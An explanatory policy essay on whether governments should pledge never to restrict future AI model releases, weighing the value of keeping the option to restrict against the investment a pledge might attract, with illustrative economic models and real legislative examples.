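# Government pledges never to restrict future AI releases: what they cost and when they bind

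## What would a pledge never to restrict AI releases promise?

A government that pledges never to restrict AI releases tries to commit itself and its successors to letting developers release any future AI model, whatever that model turns out to do. Supporters hope such pledges will attract investment, keep research open and protect developers from badly made rules. Opponents answer that nobody yet knows what future models will be able to do, and that a government should stay free to act on what it learns.

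Governments commonly leave AI releases unrestricted without promising to keep doing so. The United States is in roughly that position. Under guidelines that the Trump administration completed in August 2026, the makers of the most capable closed American models are to submit them for voluntary government testing before release, while American developers who publish their models for download are exempt, as Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The White House could end that exemption without breaking a promise. By contrast, a government that had pledged never to restrict releases would have given up the option to restrict, meaning the legal power and practical ability to limit a release later if evidence shows a need, even if it had no wish to restrict anything when it made the pledge.

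### Release and restriction

Releasing a model means making it available to outsiders, and one way to do this is to run it as a service. The model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic release their strongest models this way. The developer sees the traffic and can refuse requests, close accounts, or switch the model off.

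Alternatively, the developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, which is called an open-weight model. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) explains in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most of the capable ones now come from Chinese developers. They trail the best closed models only slightly. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute that puts the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

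Many people loosely call these models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that open source traditionally means publishing everything others need to study and rebuild a system, whereas many developers of "open" models withhold the training data or the full code. This distinction matters when drafting a law.

For a government, the larger difference is that open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because anyone can copy the files indefinitely. Anyone can also remove the model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Even users who mean no harm can weaken the safeguards this way by accident.

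A restriction is any government measure that stops a release, delays it or sets conditions on it. A ban stops the release outright. A licensing system requires the developer to get permission first. A government can also delay a release so that officials or outside evaluators can test the model. An export control bars the developer from transferring the model abroad without approval. Because files on the open internet are available everywhere, an export control that covered published weights would amount to a ban on publishing them. The 2024 *Policy Approaches* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also includes staged release, in which access widens step by step.

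These measures work very differently on hosted models and on models whose weights are published. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A company that hosts its own model can comply, but no one can do this for copies that other people have already downloaded, so a restriction on weights works mainly before publication.

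A government may keep some control after a model's weights are published. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, a public repository for models, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could reach all of these companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. This seems right for casual users, most of whom would not look elsewhere, but much less so for a capable attacker who already has the files and the hardware.

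### The four parts of a pledge

A politician who says "we will never restrict AI" leaves nearly all the terms of the promise unstated. What the government has promised depends on who makes the promise, what it covers, how long it lasts and what releases the government from it.

The reach of a pledge depends on which branch and level of government makes it. A president who makes a commitment in a speech commits only one administration. A legislature can put the same commitment into a statute, which binds ministries and agencies until that legislature or a later one changes it. In a federation, states can still restrict releases after a national pledge unless it comes with preemption, a rule that bars a lower level of government from making its own rules.

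Federal preemption of state AI laws can easily be mistaken for a pledge never to restrict releases. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft American bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would gain some relief, but Congress would not be promising to avoid restrictions of its own. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft in which Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws and also give Washington the power to block unsafe models.

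The drafter of a pledge must specify both which releases it covers and which measures it forbids. A pledge might protect only open-weight models, or only models below some level of capability. A ban is plainly a restriction, but the Senate draft also contains a duty of care, a legal obligation on AI firms to take reasonable steps against harm. Such a duty does not prohibit a release, but it may lead a developer who fears a lawsuit to hold a model back.

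Governments can also restrict things other than releases, such as the use of models or the sale of chips. In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have barred American companies from using the labs' models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to keep powerful chips away from China, partly because this would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Neither measure limits a release, so a government could adopt both without breaking its pledge, even though developers and their customers would be left with much less than they expected from it.

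"Never" is the longest term a pledge can have and the hardest to believe. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes the promise shorter and perhaps more credible. Many promises name no term. A statute without an end date lasts until legislators repeal it, which could happen after the next election or in thirty years. Readers may mistake such a promise for a permanent one.

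An escape clause, a stated condition under which the promise no longer applies, is the usual way out of such a pledge. The condition can be narrow, such as a declared war, or broad, such as public safety. A single adjective can have the same effect. A government that promises to avoid "premature" rules can impose rules without breaking its promise once it decides they are no longer premature.

Changing one part while holding the other three fixed can produce a very different promise. Take an absolute pledge, invented for the purpose:

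> The national government will never prohibit, license, delay or otherwise restrict the release of any AI model.

Now add a way out, and change nothing else:

> The national government will never prohibit, license, delay or otherwise restrict the release of any AI model, unless the legislature finds that the model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose a developer's own tests show, a month before launch, that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The absolute pledge would require the government to allow the launch or break the pledge, while the pledge with the weapons exception would allow the legislature to intervene.

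The government might not be able to step in on time, because it would need evidence about a model that hardly anyone outside the company has used. The surest way to get that evidence is to make developers submit their models for testing before release. But compulsory testing delays release, and the pledge forbids any delay before the legislature has made its finding, so the government could not demand the evidence it needs to use the exception. Officials would have to rely on voluntary testing, or watch what the best closed models can do and act in the few months before open-weight models catch up. A drafter could fix this by adding that a test of up to thirty days does not count as a restriction, but that would change what the pledge covers and so make it yet another promise.

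The exception also makes the pledge less useful to funders. Someone deciding whether to fund a model for drug design could rely on the absolute pledge, if they believed it, but with the exception they have to guess how a future legislature will interpret "substantially help".

### The nearest real promises

No government appears to have made an absolute pledge never to restrict AI releases. The closest statute is probably El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), a law to promote AI and similar technologies. Article 26 rules out any restriction on the use, modification, development or integration of open-source AI models, explicitly including their weights. The law has no end date.

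The promise looks weaker when compared with the four parts. It is an ordinary statute, and the Assembly had amended it by July 2025, less than five months after passing it (the changes concerned the agency that administers the law). It covers only open-source models, so a court that read the term strictly might exclude models whose developers keep the training data secret. It lists use, modification, development and integration, but not publication.

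The most important limit on the pledge is that Article 26 protects a use only if it complies with Salvadoran law and international agreements. A later Assembly that wanted to keep a dangerous model out of circulation could make its use illegal, which would remove the protection. Article 28 gives the law a special status relative to other statutes, which might cause some argument in court, but a new statute could deal with that expressly.

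Developers in El Salvador probably benefit more from two narrower provisions. Article 17 makes the country's risk framework compulsory only for systems that handle confidential, reserved or personal data. Article 19 shields registered developers from liability when third parties misuse their tools, if the developers can show reasonable efforts to meet safety standards.

Among heads of government, Javier Milei of Argentina has come nearest to such a pledge. In a *Financial Times* article of June 2026 he made a "commitment to keep AI unregulated", as Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports. This is wider than a pledge about releases because it covers all AI rules. But he did not say how long it would last, and he objected only to "premature and misguided" regulation, which again leaves room for rules he considers timely and sensible.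 He has put the commitment into draft legislation, but he is likely to have trouble getting it through a fractious Congress, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026). Elisa Carrió, who leads the Civic Coalition party, has already called for its rejection.

China is a doubtful candidate. Its developers publish many model weights, and its leader, Xi Jinping, called in July 2026 for the world to encourage open source, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading too much into that call. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and China's regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasize development and security equally. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

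Advocates stop short of the absolute pledge as well. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, perhaps comes closest. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises his plan: companies should build AI aggressively without government interference, and open-source AI should spread without barriers. A government could follow that plan for four years and then abandon it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter from a group of companies, asked policymakers only to avoid "premature restrictions", and Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 still permits limits on computing that serve a compelling interest. Nobody prominent asks for more, probably because "not yet" is easier to defend than "never", which would commit the speaker to a position on models that do not exist.

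### The range of positions

Permanent freedom from restriction is therefore one end of the range. Hardly anyone holds that position, though Andreessen and Milei come close. A larger group opposes restriction for now, and the White House's exemption for American open-weight models fits this view. Others want the government to build the capacity to test and monitor models and then wait, as NTIA recommended in 2024 when it advised against restricting weights "at this time" but in favour of keeping the option to do so later.

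Amodei goes further. He opposes a ban on open-weight models, but he wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that wide access helps defenders as much as attackers, mainly because in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He argues for settling such questions by testing rather than assumption. Özcan and colleagues would similarly make the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade: AI labs get protection from antitrust law and in return publish capable weights on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. The absolute pledge would forbid Amodei's proposal, because compulsory testing delays a release. It would probably allow the Manhattan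 Institute's trade, since a lab could decline it and publish whatever it liked.

Those at the far end of the debate would restrict releases now. The August article in Tech Policy Press calls for outlawing dangerous open-weight models that have failed safety assessments. It answers the common objection that only bad actors would then have these models by comparing the ban to gun laws. Governments ban guns knowing that some criminals will still get them, and the article argues that the public is safer anyway.

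## How much is the option to restrict later worth?

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in debates over land use. A government that dams a valley cannot get it back, but one that waits a year can still build the dam, and biologists may by then have found out what lives there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can by itself be a reason to hold the project back. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

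Suppose, using invented figures, that a dam would earn 1 in its first year and after that be worth either 10 or −8, with equal chances, depending on what the flooding destroys. Biologists will know which by the second year. An analyst who compares building now with never building gets an expected value of 1 + 5 − 4 = 2 and recommends building. But a government that waits a year gives up only the first year's 1 and then builds only if the dam will be worth 10, so its expected value is 5.

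Most of that 5 comes from learning. A government that waited a year and learned nothing would build anyway, for an expected value of 1. Arrow and Fisher called the difference of 4 quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the choice must be made. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat it as a kind of tax on the irreversible act. An analyst who ignores the biologists but subtracts 4 from the value of building now will still reach the right decision, which is to wait.

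Waiting is not always the better choice. If the dam earned 5 in its first year, building at once would be worth 6 and waiting would still be worth 5. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. In their account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, and the government then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result for someone who cares only about expected money, so it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Waiting has value only if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. People in a laboratory seem to follow the same logic. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will commit less today.

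### The same logic for investors

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Their standard case, as Fisher sets it out, is a factory that makes one widget a year forever and can't be resold. Suppose it costs 800 to build, widgets sell for 100 today, and from next year the price will be permanently either 150 or 50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected profit of about 386, so the option to wait is worth about 86. Dixit and Pindyck count the loss of this option as part of the cost of investing now.

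Real-options models apply when an investment is at least partly irreversible, its returns are uncertain, and the investor can delay it and learn something in the meantime. All three conditions plausibly hold for a pledge never to restrict AI releases. A government that holds off now can still pledge next year, when it will know more about the AI models.

But developers are investors too, and a data centre, like the widget factory, is a largely irreversible investment. Pindyck (1990) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that irreversible spending is especially sensitive to risk, so a government that wants more of it should care about stability and credibility. A government that keeps the option to restrict AI releases therefore gives developers a reason to delay investing. This is the best theoretical case for a pledge, and it uses the same theory as the case against one.

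The value of the option to restrict later depends on what is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For AI, the useful definition is practical: something is irreversible if it is impossible or far too costly to undo. Publishing a model's weights meets this definition, while launching a hosted model mostly does not. The pledge is irreversible only to the extent that the government keeps it. If everyone expects the government to break its promise in an emergency, it has given up little and will attract little investment.

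### Comparing the option with the pledge

An AI model is a more complicated case than a dam because officials may miss a dangerous model, restrict a harmless one, or find that a restriction does not work. A comparison has to allow for all three. The figures below are invented, and the units are arbitrary (they could be billions of dollars).

- p is the chance that a future class of models is dangerous: 0.05.
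- q is the chance that officials notice the danger in time: 0.5.
- e is the share of the harm that a restriction prevents: 0.5.
- H is the harm a dangerous class does if nobody restricts it, net of any good it does: 400.
- m is the chance that officials wrongly restrict a harmless class: 0.3.
- L is the loss from doing so: 10.
- G is the value of the extra investment that a believed pledge brings: 2.

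Under a pledge that the government keeps, society bears the full expected harm, p·H, and gains G. Without the pledge, officials restrict a class when they see a warning. If the class is dangerous, this prevents q·e·H of harm on average. If the class is harmless, it costs m·L on average. Subtracting one outcome from the other gives the value of keeping the option minus the value of a pledge that is kept:

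> p·q·e·H − (1 − p)·m·L − G

A positive result favours keeping the option, and a negative result favours the pledge.

| Case | Harm prevented | Cost of mistaken restrictions | Investment forgone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 5.00 | 2.85 | 2.00 | +0.15 |
| e falls to 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.00 | −2.35 |
| p rises to 0.10 | 10.00 | 2.70 | 2.00 | +5.30 |

The base case is very close to the break-even point. Changing one figure at a time, keeping the option is the better choice only if p is above about 4.9 percent, e is above 0.485, and G is below 2.15. Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagree only about whether restrictions work, or only about whether the danger is 5 percent likely or 4 percent.

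Because p, q, e and H are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them lowers the first term. Halving the chance of noticing a danger reduces the term as much as halving the harm does. If a restriction would prevent none of the harm, the term is zero whatever the other three values are.

A government adds little to the option's value by being quicker to restrict. If officials lower their standard of evidence so that they catch 80 percent of dangerous classes but also restrict 60 percent of harmless ones, the result is only +0.3. If they instead learn to catch 80 percent without restricting any more harmless classes, it is +3.15. Nearly all the gain comes from telling dangerous models apart from harmless ones, which depends more on testing and expertise than on willingness to act.

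The formula covers one future class of models, but a pledge never to restrict covers all of them. Suppose ten classes arrive one after another, each with the same figures, and future money is not discounted. If the pledge brings its 2 of investment only once, keeping the option comes out ahead by 19.5. If it brings 2 for every class, the lead is only 1.5. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether investors keep responding to an old pledge. The pledge also covers models in the distant future, which people now understand least, and there is no particular reason to think that p stays at 5 percent for those.

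### Why this is not quasi-option value

The base case shows why the result of this formula differs from the quasi-option value of the power to restrict.

Suppose a government keeps the option to restrict a class of models but will never learn anything more about that class. Restricting it prevents 10 of expected harm and gives up 9.5 in benefits, so the government does slightly better by restricting than by allowing, and the option is worth 0.5. A government that can wait for warnings and act on them gets 5 − 2.85 = 2.15. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning, which is 2.15 − 0.5 = 1.65. The formula includes the full 2.15, then subtracts the 2 of investment.

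Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes quasi-option value, the value of learning if one postpones, from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the net value of postponing given that one will learn. Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but Traeger, following earlier work, shows that they can differ. In the base case, the formula's +0.15 equals Dixit and Pindyck's measure, with the pledge as the investment. Their measure cannot fall below zero, however, because an investor who does not want to wait can invest immediately.

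Quasi-option value cannot be negative either, because better information never hurts someone who uses it well. The formula can go negative, partly because of G and partly because it doesn't assume that governments use information well. When e is 0.25, officials who act on every warning prevent 2.5 of harm and destroy 2.85 of benefit. A government that understood this would ignore the warnings and leave the models alone, and the result would be −2 instead of −2.35. The formula includes the extra loss of 0.35 because people who favour a pledge usually expect officials to use their power badly, and leaving it out would assume from the start that they are wrong.

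Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, finds that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when the choice is one of degree instead of all or nothing. An absolute pledge is all or nothing, but one that covers only some models, or lapses after some years, is a matter of degree, so the 1974 result does not by itself settle how far such a pledge should go.

### Learning by releasing

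In the dam example, information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with cases where only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If so, the case for some development is stronger. But Fisher and Hanemann also ask whether the information could be obtained another way, and how much development is needed to get it. A few exploratory wells may be enough.

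Developers can test some effects of an AI release beforehand, such as whether a model helps a novice make a virus. It is much harder to find out in a laboratory how a model will change schools or the job market.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this distinction formally. A planner, an imaginary government that wants the best outcome for society, chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a known benefit but may also cause damage, which would exceed the benefit. In the version Gans calls learning by doing, the planner can discover the damage only by adopting AI, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

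Invented figures make the result concrete. Let the benefit be 1 and the damage 4, and let the planner value the second period at nine tenths of the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if the chance of damage is below 25 percent. With learning by doing, and with adoption that the planner can reverse, the cut-off rises to about 39 percent. A planner who thinks damage 30 percent likely should adopt fully, expecting to lose a little at first, because one period of use will show whether to continue. (Some of the solutions printed in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips. These figures come from maximising the payoffs that Gans sets out.)

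If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner who puts the chance of damage at 20 percent, and who would have adopted fully without learning, should adopt only about 69 percent of the way, because a mistake will last into the second period. A mildly pessimistic planner, who puts the chance at 26 percent, should still adopt about 47 percent of the way instead of staying out, because adopting is the only way to find out whether it does damage.

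Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", where evidence arrives at a fixed rate regardless of how much AI people use, so there is no reason to adopt early in order to learn. If adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much to adopt in the first period. If it is irreversible, optimists should adopt more slowly.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) belongs on the lab side because it assumes that society learns about a new technology's risks over time, whatever the level of adoption. In its model of many sectors, optimal adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up. Faster technical progress can make slower adoption optimal if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology is then also more destructive, so a mistake does more damage and learning first is worth more. Acemoglu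 and Lensman also find that firms adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the social damage.

Supporters of the pledge would want to cite Gans's paper, which makes a respectable argument for releasing AI systems to see what happens, but that argument depends on the planner cutting adoption back when damage appears. A government bound by the pledge would still learn from releases, perhaps quickly, but could not use what it learned to stop the next one. In Gans's model, the pledge moves the government from the reversible case towards the irreversible one, where the argument for speed holds only for mild pessimists. Gans's assumptions therefore support releasing freely now while keeping the option to restrict.

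A government that makes the pledge could still spend money on defences. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, education, social security, and tools against misinformation, all of which would lower H. In the base case, the pledge becomes the better choice if H falls from 400 to below 388, though a few units of spending would cancel the advantage. Developers could also remain liable for damage. Another Gans paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finds that liability and other measures applied after the event do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This helps the case for the pledge if its wording leaves liability alone. Liability helps less with the worst harms, because a developer cannot pay damages greater than its assets.

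### When to wait for a warning

Both kinds of model leave open how strong a warning should be before a government acts on it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, answers this with signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from noisy evidence. Kaivanto divides the expected cost of blocking a harmless innovation by the expected cost of allowing a harmful one. If the ratio is small enough, the regulator should block the innovation without waiting for better science. If it is large enough, the regulator should allow the innovation immediately. In between, the regulator should "wait-and-monitor".

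The three worked cases above fall into the three ranges. In the base case, wrongly blocking has an expected cost of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and wrongly allowing has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.95. A warning is 1.67 times as likely from a dangerous class as from a harmless one (0.5 against 0.3), and no warning is 0.71 times as likely (0.5 against 0.7). Because the ratio lies between 0.71 and 1.67, the government should restrict if it sees a warning and otherwise allow the release, as the formula assumes.

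With e at 0.25, the ratio rises to 1.9, and even a warning does not justify a restriction. With p at 0.10, it falls to 0.45, and the government should restrict the class without waiting for a warning. Doing so would gain 9 over the pledge, compared with 5.3 if the government waited. The formula therefore understates the option's value when danger is likely, because it assumes the government always waits for evidence. The figures are invented, and very few people who oppose a pledge want restrictions on that basis today, but for anyone who believes that p is high and H is large, the same arithmetic favors restricting now.

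The middle range exists only if the evidence helps officials tell dangerous classes from harmless ones. If they restrict both equally often, q equals m and the range disappears, so any ratio below 1 calls for an immediate red light and any ratio above 1 for a green one. Kaivanto applies the same reasoning to public trust. People who think the science is worthless have no reason to wait for it, so each camp acts on its own view of the costs, and society polarises. Some of the present argument over AI looks like this, with one side seeing no use in waiting for evaluations and the other seeing no use in doing them at all.

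Kaivanto also explains how a regulator can deliberately keep a new product in the middle range. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try the product on real customers on a small scale and for a limited time, often six months, which reduces the harm if permitting it was a mistake. Kaivanto counts 142 open sandboxes worldwide in 2024 and finds none in the main surveys that was designed for general-purpose AI models. Kaivanto says a sandbox suits particular applications of such a model, not the model itself. A developer can do something similar with a hosted model by releasing it first to a small group of selected customers, but there is no equivalent for published weights.

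### Putting numbers on an unknown danger

No method yields a reliable p for models that do not exist, so the formula relies on guesses, which may reflect prejudice. But a government that makes the pledge is still making an implicit judgment about p and H, even if it never writes down numbers. It is acting as if the expected harm it could have prevented were smaller than the combined value of avoiding mistakes and attracting investment.

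Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, agree that AI rules do not suit standard cost-benefit analysis, and they discuss breakeven analysis as one alternative. In a breakeven analysis, an analyst works out how large a danger would have to be to change the decision, instead of estimating the danger itself. With the other base-case figures unchanged, a danger with a 10 percent chance would have to do about 188 units of harm to justify keeping the option. At 5 percent the figure is 388, and at 1 percent it is almost 2,000, or about 200 times the loss from a mistaken restriction. Judging whether a future model might do 200 times as much harm as a bad rule is easier than estimating the probability. The answer is surely no for a flood of spam, but it may well be yes for an engineered pandemic.

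The estimates of p and H do not have to be accurate separately, either, because the result depends mostly on their product. A class with a 0.5 percent chance of doing 4,000 units of harm gives nearly the same result as the base case (+0.015).

If someone treats H as unlimited, any p above zero is enough to outweigh any L, so keeping the option always wins and the formula no longer helps anyone decide. A supporter of the pledge can do the same with L, by supposing that a mistaken restriction would delay a cure for cancer by a decade. Kaivanto finds this problem in the strongest versions of both the precautionary principle and the innovation principle, whose defenders refuse to trade off some values at all. People who hold these versions cannot settle their disagreement by this method, or probably by any other. The comparison is useful only to people who accept that both kinds of loss are finite.

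Not knowing p is also partly a reason to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that waiting may reveal the probabilities themselves as well as the outcome. Delay gains nothing if it won't reveal them. For AI, waiting does seem to help, since each generation of models shows more about what the next can do. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by a few months, which gives officials some notice.

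Quasi-option value can matter less than the other estimates in the decision. The OECD chapter reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right. In the base case, learning is worth 1.65, while doubling p changes the result by more than 5. People who disagree about the pledge mostly disagree about how dangerous the models will be and how well governments behave, and only a little about the value of waiting.

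### An option nobody can use

The most serious objection to the option is that it may be unusable. A government can have every legal power to restrict a release and still lack the staff to judge the model, the time to act, or any means of making the restriction work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, cites a warning from management research that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the holder has a credible right and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes.

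For such a government, q or e is zero in the formula, so the first term vanishes and what remains is negative. If officials also never restrict anything, the result is −G, because they have given up the investment and received nothing for it. If they cannot recognise danger but still restrict harmless models by mistake, the result in the base case is −4.85. The objection is therefore, if anything, too mild, since a power that officials can use only badly has negative value. A government sure that it will always be in this position should make the pledge, provided that investors will believe it.

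Very few governments can be sure of that, because their own actions partly determine q and e. Officials can raise q by testing models before release and by hiring people who understand the results. They can raise e by acting before weights are published and by agreeing on common rules with other countries, although a foreign developer may release a similar model anyway. Gans describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark to license private regulators. AI firms would have to hire these regulators, and the government would judge them by results. The proposal appeals to Gans because governments could respond faster once a harm appeared.

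The formula leaves out the cost of these improvements. In the base case, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 without more mistakes adds 3 to the value of the option, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than 3 for each class of models. Under the pledge, the same spending would achieve much less, since officials could use the warnings to prepare defences but not to stop a release. A government that keeps the option but never pays for the means to use it is probably making the worst choice of the three, because developers know it may restrict them, but it cannot tell when it should.

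## What would a government gain by giving the option up?

Developers may invest less because a government could restrict their releases later, even if it never does. They spend a great deal to train a capable model before it earns anything, and they lose much of that money if they cannot release it. Officials deciding whether to restrict a finished model have no reason to count what the developer has already spent. Investors can anticipate this, and some will put their money elsewhere.

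Economists call the general problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce today may be one the government will later want to abandon. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that, because of this, a government that always does what is best in the circumstances can end up worse off, by its own standards, than one that follows a fixed rule.

This happens because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. When the time comes to choose, the government treats those actions as settled and ignores that people took them partly because they foresaw its choice. This can happen even when officials are well-meaning, agree on their goals, and know exactly what each policy will do.

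Patents are a familiar case. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that did so would get fewer new inventions. Kydland and Prescott thought American oil had a similar problem in 1977. Some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits, and argued correctly that this would not affect decisions the companies had already made. But Kydland and Prescott suspected that investors were already avoiding new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

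The paper's closest parallel to a pledge on AI is a constitution that stops workers who control a government from seizing the wealth of capitalists. The workers might choose such a constitution because people who know their wealth is safe save more, and the extra capital raises wages.

### A developer decides whether to build

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $100 million on training an open-weight model (the figures are invented). If it can publish the weights, it will earn $130 million from hosting and support. If the government blocks publication, the company can still sell access to the model as a closed service, but it will earn only $40 million.

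The model has a 60 percent chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it also gives the public a benefit of 50. It has a 40 percent chance of being useful to criminals, in which case publishing it does the public 110 of harm. Nobody can tell which it will be until the company has trained the model.

Officials who want the best for society will allow a harmless model and block a harmful one, since publishing a harmful one is worth 130 − 110 = 20 overall and blocking it is worth 40. Each decision is right at the time. But the company expects to earn only 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 40 = 94, less than the 100 it has to spend, so it never trains the model.

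If the government has pledged never to restrict a release and the company believes it, the company trains the model and makes a profit of 30. The public loses 14 on average, so society is 16 better off than with no model. The pledge does better than sensible case-by-case decisions, even though the government will regret it four times in ten.

The government could instead keep the power to block and promise to pay the company 15 whenever it blocks. The company would then just break even on average, so a payment slightly above 15 would persuade it to go ahead.

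| Policy | Company's expected profit | Public's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide after training | 0 (no model) | 0 (no model) | 0 |
| Pledge never to restrict | 30 | −14 | 16 |
| Power to block, with a payment of 15 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

A promise to compensate the company is better than a pledge never to restrict releases, because it protects the company against losing its money while still letting the government block harmful models. That promise must also be believable, and a government under pressure might try to avoid paying.

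The possible harm must also be moderate for time inconsistency to be a good reason to make the pledge. If the harm in the bad case were below 90, officials would allow publication anyway, and the company would invest without a pledge. If it were above 150, the pledge would leave society worse off than if nobody had trained the model.

Kydland and Prescott also stopped short of an absolute promise. They wanted simple rules that would be slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations", and suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. A dangerous AI model is the sort of emergency that people arguing about a pledge have in mind.

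Another of their examples supports restriction. The government would prefer that nobody built houses in a certain flood plain, but people build there because they know the government will pay for dams and levees once the houses exist. A law against building could prevent this. Like the homeowners, developers protected by a pledge might release a risky model knowing that the government would have to pay for the defences.

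### What legal uncertainty does to innovation

No government has made an absolute pledge, so the investment one would bring in is unknown. The best evidence on legal uncertainty and innovation comes from medical devices.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied American makers of medical implants. These firms bought polymers and silicone from large chemical companies such as DuPont, for which implants were a small part of the business. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued its supplier, DuPont, which had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

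In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would phase out sales of materials for permanent implants because of "unpredictable and excessive costs", according to a letter that Galasso and Luo reprint. This threatened firms that had no part in the original failures, because makers of heart valves and artificial hips needed the same materials.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices, and the gap widened over time. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. The chemical companies'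 own polymer patenting did not fall noticeably, so nearly all the decline was downstream, in implants.

The comparison is convincing for implants, and the mechanism could recur in AI, as Galasso and Luo suggest. They expect it where harms are hard to predict and where many of the firms using an input are small enough to go bankrupt if sued. A company that publishes model weights is in a similar position to DuPont's, since it supplies an input to thousands of products and earns little or nothing from most of them. If it feared being held responsible for what others did with its model, it might stop publishing, and the start-ups that build on the model would suffer most.

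But the threat to DuPont came from lawsuits, not from a regulator's power to block a product, so a pledge that left liability alone would not have helped it. The 36 percent therefore measures what fear of the law can do in an extreme case, not how much investment a pledge on releases would bring.

Congress dealt with the problem in 1998 without so broad a promise, by exempting suppliers of materials from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the law, though Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative. It did not rise above its earlier path to make up for the lost years, so some inventions were probably lost for good. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any benefit to patients from fewer faulty implants.

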